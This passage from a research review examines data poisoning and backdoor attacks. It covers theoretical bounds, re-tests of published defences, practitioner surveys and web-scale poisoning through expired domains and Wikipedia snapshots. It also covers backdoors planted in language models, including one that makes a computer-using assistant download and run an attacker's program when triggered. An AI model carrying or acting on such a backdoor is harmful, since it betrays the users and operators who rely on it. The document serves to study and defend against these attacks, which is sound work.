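where $L(h_c)$ is the average loss, or penalty for errors and near-errors, of the clean model $h_c$ on clean data. The function $\ell$ gives the largest loss that one permitted example can cause. The proof is short. Training picks the model with the lowest total loss on clean and poisoned data together, so that total can't exceed the clean model's total, and a model's error is never higher than its loss.

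A common choice is the hinge loss, for which $\ell(\mathrm{Size}) = 1+\mathrm{Size}$. With a clean loss of 0.05, a Size of 4 and 3% poison, no attack can raise the error above $0.05 + 0.03\times 5 = 0.20$.

The team tested four leading attacks at 3% poison. The table shows the strongest result for each dataset on a support vector machine, a common type of linear model.

| Dataset | Error without poison (%) | Increase (points) | Sep/SD | Sep/Size |
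|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 6 or 9 | 0.3 | 2.7 | 6.92 | 0.24 |
| MNIST, 1 or 7 | 1.2 | 2.4 | 6.25 | 0.23 |
| Adult (census records) | 21.5 | 3.2 | 9.65 | 0.33 |
| Dogfish (dogs and fish) | 0.8 | 7.9 | 5.14 | 0.05 |
| MNIST, 4 or 9 | 4.3 | 6.6 | 4.44 | 0.14 |
| Enron (spam email) | 2.9 | 31.9 | 1.18 | 0.01 |
| Enron without borderline emails | 0.2 | 33.1 | 1.18 | 0.01 |

A model's error before poisoning is a poor predictor of how much damage poisoning does. The Adult model misclassified more than a fifth of clean examples but barely got worse after poisoning, while the filtered Enron model went from almost perfect to misclassifying a third. The two ratios predict the damage much better, but this is a correlation across seven datasets, including three pairs of MNIST digits and two versions of Enron. For Adult, the ratios also depend on leaving out test examples that the clean model got wrong.

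Suya and colleagues trained linear models on several neural networks' internal representations of trucks and ships from CIFAR-10. With better networks, the Sep/SD and Sep/Size ratios were higher and poisoning increased the error less. The correlation between each ratio and the increase in error was −0.98. When the networks had been trained without trucks or ships, the correlations were −0.66 for Sep/SD and −0.90 for Sep/Size. The images were the same throughout, so resistance to poisoning does not depend on the dataset alone.

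This setting resembles the common practice of downloading a network and training only a linear last layer. The theory is less useful when the whole network learns from poisoned data. Suya and colleagues compared a small network on MNIST with a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. Both ratios were higher for CIFAR-10, which should have made it more resistant, but published attacks raised its error by 13.7 points, compared with 9.6 for MNIST. For web data, a developer would also have to know which examples an attacker can submit and which ones the filters remove, because these determine Size. *On the Effects of Adversarial Perturbations on Distribution Robustness* (2026) finds that separability is also important for how adversarial training affects accuracy on changed data, but it relies mainly on synthetic data because separability is hard to measure on real images.

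### A share of the data or a number of images

If success depends on the poisoning rate, an attacker needs 8,000 times as many poisoned images for a dataset of 400 million images as for CIFAR-10. If it depends on the number of poisoned images, five might be enough for either dataset.

The Lethal Dose Conjecture, which Suya and colleagues discuss, supports using the poisoning rate to carry results between datasets. It concerns attacks on a single test example. If the most efficient learning method needs $n$ clean examples to get that example right, the best defence should tolerate a number of poisoned examples proportional to $N/n$, where $N$ is the size of the dataset. For a given $n$, the tolerable number therefore grows in proportion to the dataset. The paper that proposed the conjecture proves it only in special cases, and $n$ is usually unknown.

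The conjecture is about the best possible defence, and ordinary training may do much worse. For language models, *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025) reports that the number of poison samples matters more than their percentage of the training data.

Peinemann, Arnold and colleagues (2025), in *Provable one-poison backdoor attacks on linear models and ReLU neural networks*, prove that even one example can be enough to plant a backdoor. The catch is how extreme it has to be. For a linear classifier, its length (its Euclidean distance from zero) must exceed

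$$r=\tfrac12\left(n\tau R+\sqrt{n^2\tau^2R^2+\tfrac4C}\right).$$

Here $n$ is the number of training examples, $R$ is the length of the longest clean example, and $C$ is a training setting. $\tau$ limits how closely any clean example may line up with the attacker's random direction. For a large dataset, $r$ is about $n\tau R$, so the single example has to get longer as the training set grows.

On CIFAR-10, a random direction typically has a cosine of about $1/\sqrt{3{,}072}=0.018$ with an image. With 50,000 images, $n\tau$ is then at least 900, so the poisoned example would be at least 900 times as long as the longest clean one. No valid image could be that long, because each pixel value has a maximum. Peinemann and colleagues found that much smaller examples worked in their experiments, which included CIFAR-10, but did not study whether a filter would catch these examples.

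The requirement disappears if the clean data never varies in some direction. For a linear classifier, the poisoned example then needs a length of only $1/\sqrt{C}$, whatever the size of the dataset. The always-dark corner in Gu and colleagues' digit images is close to this case. Colour photograph datasets rarely have a pixel that is the same in every image, so a trigger that works on digits when small may have to be much larger on CIFAR-10.

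### A stronger trigger can be a weaker attack

Flynn, Yaron Goldhirsh and colleagues (2026), in *When Stronger Triggers Backfire*, extend this reasoning to data that varies in every direction, again with Gaussian classes and linear models. The attacker adds a trigger of strength $\alpha$ to some training examples and gives them false labels, while the trigger used later has a fixed strength. For one standard loss, the classifier's response to the trigger is approximately

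$$h(\alpha)=\frac{a\alpha}{b+c\alpha^2},$$

where $a$, $b$ and $c$ depend on the data, the poisoning rate and the training settings. The response rises at first, peaks at $\alpha=\sqrt{b/c}$ and then falls. A very strong trigger makes the poisoned examples so easy to classify that a small weight on it is enough, and the weaker trigger used later then has little effect. The peak differs between datasets, so a strength tuned on CIFAR-10 may be wrong elsewhere.

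The best trigger direction also depends on the dataset: it is the direction in which the clean data varies least, because there the classifier has the least other information to weigh against the trigger. Flynn and colleagues saw the same patterns in a ResNet-18 trained on two CIFAR-10 classes with 5% poison, using a 2-by-2-pixel trigger to test the effect of strength.

They also found that clean accuracy rises with the strength of the training trigger, and attributed this to noise proportional to the ratio of dimensions to training examples. For two CIFAR-10 classes, that ratio is 3,072 / 10,000, or about 0.3. For 400 million photographs of 640 by 480 pixels it is about 0.002, so the effect should be far smaller. But the calculation is for a linear model, which has one weight per colour value. A neural network can have millions of weights for the same image, and the theory doesn't establish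 which number to use as the number of dimensions.

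## Surveys of published defences and of people who run AI systems

Researchers cannot reliably predict from theory how a CIFAR-10 result will change on a larger dataset, so the best evidence comes from repeating the experiment on larger data. Few researchers who propose defences do this. Abad and colleagues read 183 papers for their review of backdoor defences, recorded which datasets, attacks and networks each used, and reran some of the defences.

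### How researchers tested 183 defences

The reviewers collected all 181 backdoor-defence papers they found from 2018 to 2025 at nine leading conferences, four on computer security and five on AI. They added two papers from elsewhere, STRIP and Fine-Pruning, because many teams compare their own defences with these. Three quarters of the 181 appeared in 2023 or later, and the count for 2025 is incomplete because NeurIPS, one of the largest AI conferences, had not yet taken place.

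Over 73% of the teams tested on MNIST or CIFAR-10, and about 20% used ImageNet. Abad and colleagues describe the 73% this way in their introduction, but in their conclusion they describe it as the share that used only those two datasets. The introduction is probably right, because they also report that most teams used three datasets.

The attacks in these papers are old. The two most common, BadNets and Blended (which lays a faint second picture over the whole image), date from 2017, and the newest of the five most common dates from 2021. Most are dirty-label attacks with a visible trigger, which makes them easier to catch with a defence that looks for false labels or odd patches. About 58% of the papers considered an adaptive attacker (67% at security conferences and 55% at AI ones). Only nine of the 183 papers reported measuring how noticeable the attack was.

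Many papers also don't report how the defence affects accuracy on clean data or how long it takes to run. At the AI conferences about 65% reported the attack success rate but only 48% reported clean accuracy, and at the security conferences the figures were 80% and 39%. About 5% gave the running time. Clean accuracy matters because a defence that removes a backdoor by ruining the network could still get a perfect result on attack success rate.

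*Two Sides of the Same Coin* (Zhao and Wressnegger, 2025) is an example of fairly careful testing. Zhao and Wressnegger deliberately train a strongly backdoored network and use it to pick out the poisoned images. They tried six attacks, one of them clean-label, and included an adaptive attack in an appendix. They used CIFAR-10, GTSRB and Tiny ImageNet. They call Tiny ImageNet "large-scale", though it has less than a tenth as many training images as ImageNet. For the five dirty-label attacks they altered 10% of the training set, ten times the share in the standard CIFAR-10 experiment.

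### The same defences on larger images

Abad and colleagues re-tested 16 defences (in some places they count 15) on MNIST, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet. They used a ResNet-18, a VGG-19, a DenseNet-121 and a vision transformer, and five attacks, one of which (Narcissus) is clean-label. They tested each defence at poisoning rates of 0.5%, 1%, 5% and 20%, and also on unpoisoned data. Of more than 3,000 runs, 2,798 succeeded.

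The table gives results, as percentages, for nine of the defences at a poisoning rate of 1%, averaged over attacks and networks. Without poisoning or defences, the four networks average about 80% accuracy on CIFAR-100 and 69% on ImageNet.

| Defence | CIFAR-100: ASR | CIFAR-100: clean accuracy | ImageNet: ASR | ImageNet: clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadExpert | 73.9 | 82.1 | 57.3 | 76.8 |
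| Spectral Signatures | 63.5 | 57.9 | 84.6 | 16.0 |
| Scale-Up | 62.4 | 63.2 | 84.7 | 19.6 |
| CBD | 46.0 | 59.9 | 27.8 | 32.7 |
| PDB | 36.7 | 64.8 | did not finish | did not finish |
| NAD | 33.2 | 64.5 | 50.0 | 0.1 |
| I-BAU | 24.6 | 40.2 | 0.9 | 2.1 |
| Metasift | 22.7 | 12.3 | 0.2 | 70.8 |
| Trap and Replace | 18.1 | 55.2 | 2.9 | 14.6 |

The averages are rough because they exclude failed runs. That may be why BadExpert's accuracy is higher than that of the undefended networks.

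NAD and PDB did best on the smaller datasets. On MNIST they kept the attack success rate between 10% and 18% with at least 92% accuracy, and on CIFAR-100 they offered the best overall compromise between low attack success and high accuracy. On ImageNet, NAD left networks with 0.1% accuracy, the same as random guessing among 1,000 classes. PDB did not finish within ten hours, so it may be too slow for ImageNet, but the test did not show whether it would have removed the backdoor.

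Only Metasift, which selects a clean part of the data before training, still protected the network and kept it accurate on ImageNet. The others mostly left the backdoor working or made the network useless, and Spectral Signatures and Scale-Up did both.

Some of the attack success rates on ImageNet have little to do with backdoors. The rate was 50% for NAD even when the training data contained no poison, and 62.5% for another defence, Reback. Both left the networks with 0.1% accuracy. These networks had probably collapsed and gave every image the same label. The attack success rate for such a network is 100% if that label is the attacker's and 0% if not, so the average is only the share of networks that gave the attacker's label.

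Metasift's good result on ImageNet also rests on only three of the five attacks, all of them dirty-label. Without any defence, Narcissus succeeded less than 2% of the time and AdvDoor less than 0.1%, so neither attack could test the defence. Narcissus failed partly because it can alter only one class, and an ImageNet class is about 0.1% of the training set. The reviewers criticise the field for neglecting clean-label attacks, but none of their own clean-label attacks worked on ImageNet, their largest dataset.

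### Settings tuned on small data

Every defence has settings, such as how many suspicious images to discard or how long to retrain. The reviewers left these at the values in each team's published code. They considered this the only fair and realistic choice, but acknowledge that it probably made several defences look worse than they are. Most teams developed their defences on small datasets, so the default values presumably suit those.

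The runs without poison support this explanation. On clean CIFAR-100 data, I-BAU reduced accuracy to 39.6%, Metasift to 12.6% and a defence called AIBD to 3.6%. Tuning the defences for CIFAR-100 might have prevented much of this loss.

Metasift kept full accuracy on ImageNet but lost nearly all of it on CIFAR-100, which also doesn't fit the idea that ImageNet is simply a harder version of CIFAR-100. One possible reason is that CIFAR-100 has only 500 training images per class, against about 1,280 in ImageNet, so a setting that keeps a small clean part of the data may leave too few images to learn from. A researcher who used CIFAR-100 to decide which defences were worth the extra compute of an ImageNet test would have rejected the only one that passed.

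The biggest gap in the re-tests is CIFAR-10, which Abad and colleagues found to be the field's most common dataset but did not run the defences on. Schwarzschild and colleagues compared poisoning attacks whose original test settings had been just as inconsistent. They first re-created the published results and then changed one detail at a time. Abad and colleagues did not re-create the published results first, so when a defence fails in their tests, a reader can't tell whether it has reached a real limit, has unsuitable settings or isn't running as its makers intended. They used official code, which makes the last possibility less likely.

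Results also vary by chance. The reviewers ran one test ten times for each defence, using a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100 with a 0.5% poisoning rate. Clean accuracy was mostly stable, but the attack success rate varied widely for more than half of the defences. A ten-point difference between two defences in the table may therefore mean little, but a fall in accuracy from 64.5% to 0.1% is unlikely to be due to chance.

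If an operator downloads one of these defences and runs it unchanged on large photographs, it will probably fail. The re-tests don't show whether the ideas behind the defences would work there after proper tuning.

### What outsiders can reach in working systems

A defence is worth using only if somebody can carry out the attack it protects against. Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2023) asked 271 people who build or run AI systems what an outsider could reach. They presented the study, *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security*, at the USENIX Security conference in 2024. They recruited respondents from April to July 2023 through personal contacts, LinkedIn, Twitter and online groups for machine-learning engineers. The questionnaire was anonymous and unpaid, and 201 people answered all 43 questions. About half of the respondents had models in production, and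 77% worked for companies headquartered in Europe or North America.

The table shows how many described a system that meets the conditions for each kind of attack.

| What the attacker needs | Share of respondents |
|---|---|
| Direct access to the training data | 6.6% |
| Direct access to the training data, and a way to submit inputs later (backdoor) | 4.7% |
| A copy of the model, and a way to submit inputs (white-box adversarial example) | 4.1% |
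| A way to submit inputs, without a copy of the model (black-box adversarial example) | 34.6% |
| A developer who fine-tunes somebody else's model | 48.1% |

Training data was closed to outsiders in 71.6% of cases, but closed data may still have come from public sources. Among respondents with closed training data, 47.1% took none of it from public sources and 17.4% took more than half. Someone who alters a web page before the developer copies it can change the training data without access to the company's own files.

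The 4.1% figure for white-box attacks is a problem for research on adversarial examples, because AutoAttack relies mostly on white-box access. But the figure may be too low. Almost half of the respondents fine-tune outside models, and if the original model is public, an attacker can study it and try what they learn on the fine-tuned version. This fine-tuning also makes transfer-learning experiments, such as those with Bullseye Polytope, more relevant. Grosse and colleagues used an earlier survey for comparison, and only 12 of its 32 backdoor papers studied fine-tuning.

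They conclude that researchers often assume too powerful an attacker. Of those 32 papers, 20 altered between 10% and 30% of the training data, as did 13 of the papers on attacks that lower overall accuracy. Most respondents took either very little or a great deal of their data from public sources, and a share between 10% and 30% was the least common.

The share of data from public sources is the most that an outsider could alter, so an attack that needs 10% is possible wherever that share is 10% or more, including at companies that take nearly everything from the web. Grosse and colleagues reason the same way about an attack that needs 5%, which they say could affect 40.6% of cases. But a single attacker is unlikely to control all of a company's public sources. An experiment that alters 1% of CIFAR-10 requires much less altered data than most of the papers Grosse and colleagues criticise.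 The detector attacks that altered 10% to 50% of COCO's images are more open to their objection.

Eight of 11 black-box attacks needed between 100 and 1,000 queries, meaning inputs submitted to the model to see how it responds, but only 4.8% of respondents set a limit in that range. Another 36.5% allowed no queries, about 15.5% allowed fewer than 100, and about 15.5% set no limit. An attack that needs a few hundred queries also works where there is no limit, but not on systems that allow none or fewer than 100.

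The survey gives some support for testing on datasets with small inputs, but it doesn't show that image systems in industry resemble CIFAR. Over half of the respondents worked with inputs of 10 to 1,000 values, fewer than the 3,072 in a CIFAR image, and inputs as large as ImageNet's were uncommon. However, the questionnaire covered every kind of AI, and an input with 50 values is more likely to be a row in a customer database than a photograph. Grosse and colleagues name CIFAR as an example for a group that made up 5.5% of respondents. Inputs in that group are about the size of CIFAR's, but the training sets have only 100 to 1,000 examples, compared with CIFAR's 50,000.

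The small percentages are also weak evidence. The 4.7% who met the conditions for a backdoor are about 13 people. The researchers put the margin of error at around 6 percentage points for the whole sample, but that assumes random sampling, and the respondents were volunteers, most of whom had heard of the study through professional networks. Companies that refuse to discuss security are probably missing. Respondents could also report only the kinds of access they knew about, and the researchers note that the real threat may be larger.

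### What companies say about attacks

Before chatbots became common, Kumar, Nyström and colleagues (2020) interviewed developers and security staff at 28 organisations for a Microsoft study, *Adversarial Machine Learning – Industry Perspectives*. Of the 25 organisations that gave a usable answer, 22 said they lacked the right tools to secure their machine-learning systems, though the paper's introduction gives this as 25 of 28. Only six were ready to assign staff to the problem. One security analyst said attacks on machine learning looked "futuristic" and was more worried about phishing emails and ordinary malware.

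When the interviewers asked which attack would hurt most, ten organisations chose poisoning, four chose backdoored models and two chose adversarial examples. None chose adversarial examples in the physical world. Kumar and colleagues suspect that poisoning stood out because of Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that learned from Twitter users and soon began posting abuse. They also note that none of the organisations had cars or drones, which would explain why none chose physical attacks such as altered road signs. Ten of the 28 organisations were cybersecurity firms and none were startups, so the answers cover only part of the industry.

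*Machine Learning Security in Industry* (2022), an earlier questionnaire by Grosse's team, described specific attacks to practitioners and asked whether each was relevant to their work. Respondents could also answer that they didn't understand the scenario, which was sensible because many people in the field had never encountered the terms. According to Grosse and colleagues, the study found real cases of both poisoning and altered inputs, though few of them.

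Security Boulevard's *Survey Surfaces Rising Tide of Cyberattacks Involving AI* (2025) reports a much larger number: 26% of 3,001 security managers surveyed in Britain and the United States in 2025 said that their organisation had been a victim of data poisoning. IO, which commissioned the survey, sells software for managing information security. It defines poisoning broadly, to include any corruption of training data that manipulates outcomes.

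The 26% of organisations that reported being poisoned within a year is hard to reconcile with the 6.6% of Grosse's respondents whose training data was open to outsiders. Public data sources and two more years of growth in AI use could explain part of the difference. But the people who answered were security managers, who may not know how their company's models were trained, and a well-made backdoor leaves ordinary accuracy almost unchanged, so it is unclear how a quarter of them could have known. The figure is better read as a measure of concern, or of how many incidents managers now call poisoning, than as a count of attacks.

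Other surveys point to the same difficulty. Grosse and colleagues asked their respondents how easily they would notice an attack, on a scale from 1 to 100, but discarded the answers because they were spread around the middle with no useful pattern. Alsop (2026) reports in *A third of European organisations don't know if they've been hit* that 35% of European organisations in a 2026 poll by ISACA, an association for IT professionals, couldn't say whether an AI-powered cyberattack had hit them. That poll covered attacks that use AI, not attacks on AI models, but a hidden backdoor would be even harder to notice.

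In a survey of 3,934 business and technology leaders by the consultancy PwC, attacks on AI systems were the cyber threat for which companies felt least prepared (Markovic, 2026, *Botnets, adversarial attacks and data poisoning top leaders' AI threat list*). Security teams surveyed by the publisher O'Reilly worried more about employees leaking data through AI tools (Markovic, 2026, *Security pros reckon the biggest AI risk comes with an employee badge*). A company can hold both views, since it can feel unprepared for an attack without expecting one soon.

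Academic surveys from the last two years are scarce and small. Kakkad, Chung and colleagues (2026), in *Comparative Insights on Adversarial Machine Learning from Industry and Academia*, questioned 12 professionals, some of them recruited at a 2023 conference. They report that people with a background in cybersecurity were more concerned about attacks on machine learning. However, they ran six such comparisons on the same 12 people. A Bonferroni correction would lower the significance threshold to 0.05/6, or about 0.008, and both cybersecurity results (p = 0.017 and p = 0.035) are above it.

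### What developers report when nobody asks them

Nguyen, Le and Babar (2025), in *Securing the AI Supply Chain*, studied what developers had already written, so their results do not depend on who chooses to answer a questionnaire or how its questions are worded. They gathered 2.2 million discussions from GitHub and Hugging Face, two sites where developers share code and models, and used a language model to pick out 312,868 (14%) that concerned security. A search for obvious security words would have found only about 1% of the discussions. They then read a sample of 753 closely and sorted the problems into 32 types.

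The most frequent problems included software components that don't work together and model files that can run harmful code when opened, neither of which requires a poisoned image. In one case, attackers tampered with a software package from Ultralytics, which publishes the YOLOv5 and YOLOv8 detectors, so that it secretly mined cryptocurrency on users' computers. Developers noticed because the program behaved strangely. Tampering with a package in this way is a simpler way to harm an object detector's users than altering a fifth of COCO.

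The discussions can also miss attacks, since developers can only report what they notice. A hidden miner slows the computer down, but a backdoor may give no such sign. Nguyen and colleagues also found that problems with models and data often had no concrete solution, while software faults usually had one. Poisoning rarely appears in such records, which is good evidence that developers spend their time on other problems, but weaker evidence that nobody poisons their data.

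### The case for small shared datasets

CIFAR-10 is still worth using because it makes results easier to compare and lets a small group check somebody else's claim. *Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning* makes a related case for teaching and applied work. It describes research on very large models as having moved away from the small, reproducible studies that readers in those areas can follow and repeat.

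The amount of computing the re-tests needed is an argument for small datasets. The successful runs took more than 170 days of computing, or close to an hour and a half each on average. Including preparation and failed attempts, the study by Abad and colleagues used the full annual allowance of two accounts on the Dutch national supercomputer. Some ImageNet runs failed because they needed more than 300 gigabytes of memory. If conferences required such tests for every paper, many university groups could no longer take part.

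The reviewers recommend using both simple and hard datasets, networks from different families, and both old and new attacks. They say that variety matters more than the number of tests. A team could do most of its work on CIFAR-10 and then run a few configurations on ImageNet. The reviewers also want a public list of baseline results, so that each new paper doesn't have to repeat old experiments. RobustBench already provides one for adversarial examples.

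Even critics of small datasets find them hard to avoid. *Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor* (Abad, Franch and colleagues, 2026), by the review's lead author and three others, used only CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet. It showed that after a defence had made the original trigger useless, an attacker could calculate other patterns that still set off the backdoor more than 90% of the time. This matters for any dataset, because nearly every test of a defence uses only the trigger that the experimenter planted. A counterexample on CIFAR-10 is enough to show that a low attack success rate doesn't prove a backdoor is gone, but a defence that succeeds on CIFAR-10 still needs to be tested on larger images.

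The 183 papers are an uneven sample of the field. The reviewers left out journals and other good conferences, and companies seldom publish the defences they use on their own systems. Conferences also tend to accept methods that beat older ones on familiar tests, which gives researchers a reason to choose those tests. An operator's private evaluation may be much more thorough than any in the review, or the operator may not have done one.

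## Poisoning measured in real training pipelines

CIFAR-10 is a fixed archive. Krizhevsky offers it in three file formats and publishes a checksum for each, a short code calculated from the file's contents. Changing even one pixel would almost certainly change the checksum, so an outsider can't slip images into the file unnoticed. Researchers who study poisoning on CIFAR therefore alter their own copy, which skips the step a real attacker might find hardest, getting the altered images into the dataset.

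Large web datasets such as LAION-5B are published as lists of web addresses with captions, and each developer downloads the pictures from the original websites. LAION-5B covers five billion pictures, which would fill several hundred terabytes, and copyright and privacy rules also discourage distributing copies. The picture at an address can change at any time, even though the list stays the same.

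### What an outsider could have bought

Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023), in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, tested whether an outsider could exploit this. When an owner stops paying for a domain name, anyone can buy it and choose what appears there. A developer who later downloads the listed images gets the new owner's picture with the old caption. The researchers looked for lapsed domains in a range of datasets and calculated how many images someone could control for $1,000. The table lists six of the datasets, and its last column is the purchasable share multiplied by the dataset's size.

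| Dataset | Year | Images (millions) | Images at lapsed names | Share purchasable for $1,000 | Number of images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FaceScrub | 2014 | 0.10 | 4.51% | at least 0.61% | about 600 |
| VGG Face | 2015 | 2.6 | 3.70% | at least 0.17% | about 4,400 |
| CC3M | 2018 | 3.3 | 1.04% | at least 0.08% | about 2,600 |
| LAION-400M | 2021 | 408 | 0.71% | at least 0.05% | about 200,000 |
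| COYO-700M | 2022 | 747 | 1.51% | at least 0.10% | about 750,000 |
| LAION-2B-en | 2022 | 2,323 | 0.29% | at least 0.01% | about 230,000 |

An attacker can usually buy control of a larger share of an older dataset, because more of its websites have disappeared, but the same money buys far more images in the big new ones. Controlling 0.01% of the images in LAION-400M or COYO-700M took only $60 a year. COYO-700M was vulnerable on the day it came out, because its makers had taken nearly a year to collect it and some of the domain names had expired by the time they published the list.

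To find out whether anyone still downloaded these datasets, the team took over six expired domain names for each of ten datasets and recorded the requests for a year. They counted a download only if one visitor requested at least 90% of the images they controlled in a dataset, and if at least half of that visitor's requests to their sites were for images from that dataset. By that rule, an attacker could have poisoned more than 800 downloads in six months. In *Poisoning web-scale training datasets is practical*, a talk about the study, Carlini said that anyone who had recently downloaded one of these datasets had trusted him not to poison it. The team poisoned none of the downloads, and their server answered every image request with "not found". A notice on each site explained the study and offered to return the domain name to its previous owner.

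An attacker who controls 40,000 training images may still fail to make a model misbehave, so Carlini and colleagues tested the effect by replacing 1,000 pictures in their own copy of LAION-400M and training a model to match pictures with captions. They replaced only images that an attacker could have gained control of for $1,000, and they left the captions unchanged because an attacker who takes over a website can't edit them. In one test, the attack made the model recognise a particular picture as the wrong kind of object 60% of the time. In another, it made a filter for sexual and other unsafe images reject a harmless picture more than 90% of the time.

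A thousand images is twice the number in the standard CIFAR-10 test, but a 4,000 times smaller share of the dataset. The 60% is a rough figure because the test covered only ten target classes, and it comes from a simulation. Nobody knows whether any of the 800 downloads was used in a working product, or what its developer would have filtered out first.

The second weakness affects datasets built from Wikipedia. Developers use complete snapshots, which Wikipedia makes on a published schedule, rather than copying the live site. Editors usually remove vandalism quickly, but a false edit that is live when a snapshot is taken stays in that snapshot permanently. From records of past edits, Carlini and colleagues estimated that a well-timed attacker could get false text into 6.5% of English articles, with estimates for other languages ranging from 0.95% to 25.3%. They made no edits themselves, and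 they expect that editing limits and bans would keep a real attacker well below these figures, so 6.5% is best read as a measure of how predictable the snapshots were.

### Checksums for pictures on the web

Checksums, which CIFAR already has, are the obvious protection for a dataset distributed as a list of image addresses. If its makers publish one for every picture, a developer can discard any picture that has changed. After Carlini and colleagues warned them, the makers of six datasets, including CC3M and LAION-400M, began to publish checksums. The researchers also added an option to verify checksums in img2dataset, the program that made about three quarters of the requests they had recorded.

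Checking pictures against their original checksums excludes many that are probably harmless. Of the 3.3 million pictures in CC3M, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million matched their original checksum. A strict check would discard the other 1.8 million, though most had probably just been resized or saved again by their owners. A comparison that tolerates small changes would keep more pictures, but an attacker can design a picture to pass it.

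Developers therefore have a reason to leave checksum verification off, and some could not have used it. Three large datasets released after the first version of the paper had no checksums. FaceScrub and another old face dataset did, but only one of the six popular download programs the team examined for each dataset could verify them. Checksums also don't help if an image was already poisoned when the dataset's makers compiled the list.

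For Wikipedia, the researchers suggested taking the articles in random order, or holding each snapshot back for a day to include trusted editors' corrections. On English Wikipedia, waiting a day instead of five minutes would raise the share of vandalism that editors catch from 50% to 90%. Wikimedia, the foundation behind Wikipedia, acknowledged the weakness.

A developer can also search the pictures themselves for poison. *Detecting Backdoor Samples in Contrastive Language Image Pretraining* (2025) describes a method, tested on CC3M, that trains a model on the suspect data and looks for pictures that the model represents very differently from their neighbours, which is typical of poison when there is only a little of it. Removing the most unusual 10% of the data and retraining cut the attack success rate to below 1% for most of the triggers tested and barely changed accuracy. This discards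 much less data than a strict checksum, which 62% of the surviving pictures fail. But unlike a checksum, the search only works if the model represents the poison differently from other pictures.

### A fixed number of poisoned documents

The price of an attack on a web dataset depends on how many images or pages the attacker needs, so it matters whether that number grows with the dataset. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* tested this on text by training language models from scratch with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters (adjustable numbers). Each model trained on about 20 tokens (words or parts of words) per parameter, so the largest got more than 20 times as much text as the smallest. The researchers mixed in 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents and repeated each combination three times. Extra runs on half or double the usual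 amount of text brought the total to 72 models.

Each poisoned document began with ordinary text, followed by a trigger phrase and then gibberish. The backdoor worked if the finished model wrote gibberish after the trigger but normal text otherwise. A hundred poisoned documents were not enough, but 250 worked about equally well on all four model sizes.

| Model size | Poisoned documents | Share of the training text |
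|---|---|---|
| 600 million parameters | 250 | 0.0035% |
| 13 billion parameters | 250 | 0.00016% |

Reporting only percentages would suggest that the larger model was about 20 times easier to poison. Percentages can also make an attack look impossible. Earlier work had assumed that an attacker controls 0.1% of the text, which for the largest model would be 260 million tokens, or roughly 155,000 documents of the length used here. Few people could plant that many, but almost anyone could publish 250 web pages.

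In the team's other tests, the number of poisoned examples also mattered more than their share of the training data. In one, the team trained a model to switch from English to German. In another, they fine-tuned an existing model to comply with harmful requests after a trigger, and increasing the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference to the success rate.

The study measured how easily a backdoor can be inserted, but didn't test whether the gibberish backdoor would survive the several further stages of training that commercial models go through before anyone uses them. Fortune (2025) reports that the researchers considered this backdoor unlikely to pose a significant risk in the most advanced models.

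In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested whether a more dangerous behaviour would survive later training on clean data. They poisoned 0.1% of a training text of 100 billion tokens, then used only clean data to turn the models into assistants that carry out commands on a computer. The poisoning was meant to make the assistant download and run the attacker's program when a request mentioned a certain kind of file path. After the clean training, the largest model, with 4 billion parameters, did so at least once in 32 attempts for 92.7% of the test requests, compared with 51.9% and 13.1% for the two smaller models. With a rare string of symbols as the trigger, even the largest model reached only 10.5%.

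This attack used far more poison than the gibberish test, about 100 million tokens compared with 420,000. Hu and colleagues also tried much lower poisoning rates, and the attack's success rate on the largest model was still above zero at 0.0005% poison, or about 500,000 tokens. All three models trained on the same amount of text, so the experiment doesn't show whether the amount of poison needed would stay constant as the dataset grows.

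Later training sometimes removes a backdoor. In *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026), poisoning 2% of the fine-tuning examples gave an attack success rate above 90%, but further training on clean data about which answers people prefer disabled the backdoor. The same kind of training barely affected Hu and colleagues' backdoor. One likely reason is that the first backdoor produced harmful answers, which preference training teaches a model to avoid, while Hu and colleagues' produced a computer command that this training rarely covers.

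### Would the same number work for images?

Nobody seems to have run the equivalent experiment on images, keeping the number of poisoned pictures fixed while varying the dataset from the size of CIFAR to the size of LAION. Existing results point weakly in the same direction. In the CC3M experiments, poisoning 0.01% of the data, or roughly 300 pictures, was enough to get a chosen image misclassified every time. Carlini and colleagues used about three times as many pictures on a dataset more than 100 times larger and succeeded 60% of the time. If success depended on the share of poisoned data, they should have needed about 40,000 pictures. But these were separate attacks on different models, and the attacker in the CC3M experiments could also write the captions, so the comparison doesn't measure how one attack scales.

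Poisoning may work differently on images than on text, for two reasons. First, a trigger phrase can be a string that occurs nowhere else in the training text, so the model learns nothing about it from clean documents, however many there are. This resembles the special case in Peinemann and colleagues' theorem where the clean data never varies in some direction and the size of the dataset stops mattering. A visual trigger such as a patch or a T-shirt shares its colours and edges with millions of ordinary pictures, so clean pictures may weaken what the model learns about it. Second, a visual trigger looks different each time a camera captures it, while a phrase stays exactly as the attacker typed it.

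Larger language models also learn more from each example, which may offset the extra clean text they see. Training the same small ResNet-18 on more photographs wouldn't have that effect. Model size can't be the whole explanation, since the fine-tuning tests kept the model the same and added a hundred times more clean data, but it is another reason not to apply the figure of 250 to images.

### Documented cases up to late 2026

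In the same talk, Carlini said that despite some 6,000 papers on adversarial machine learning there were "almost no 'real' attacks". There are exceptions for altered inputs, such as the cropped and blurred phishing pages that Vassilev and colleagues describe, but the remark still holds for poisoned training data in late 2026.

In *Data Poisoning Primer*, a report for an Israeli security institute, Hershkovitz (2026) argues that data poisoning is no longer hypothetical and presents four "real-world" cases. Two of them are research studies. The study by Carlini and colleagues did not poison anyone's data, and a 2018 experiment on a model that predicts doses of the blood thinner warfarin harmed no patients. The other two are a chatbot and a propaganda campaign.

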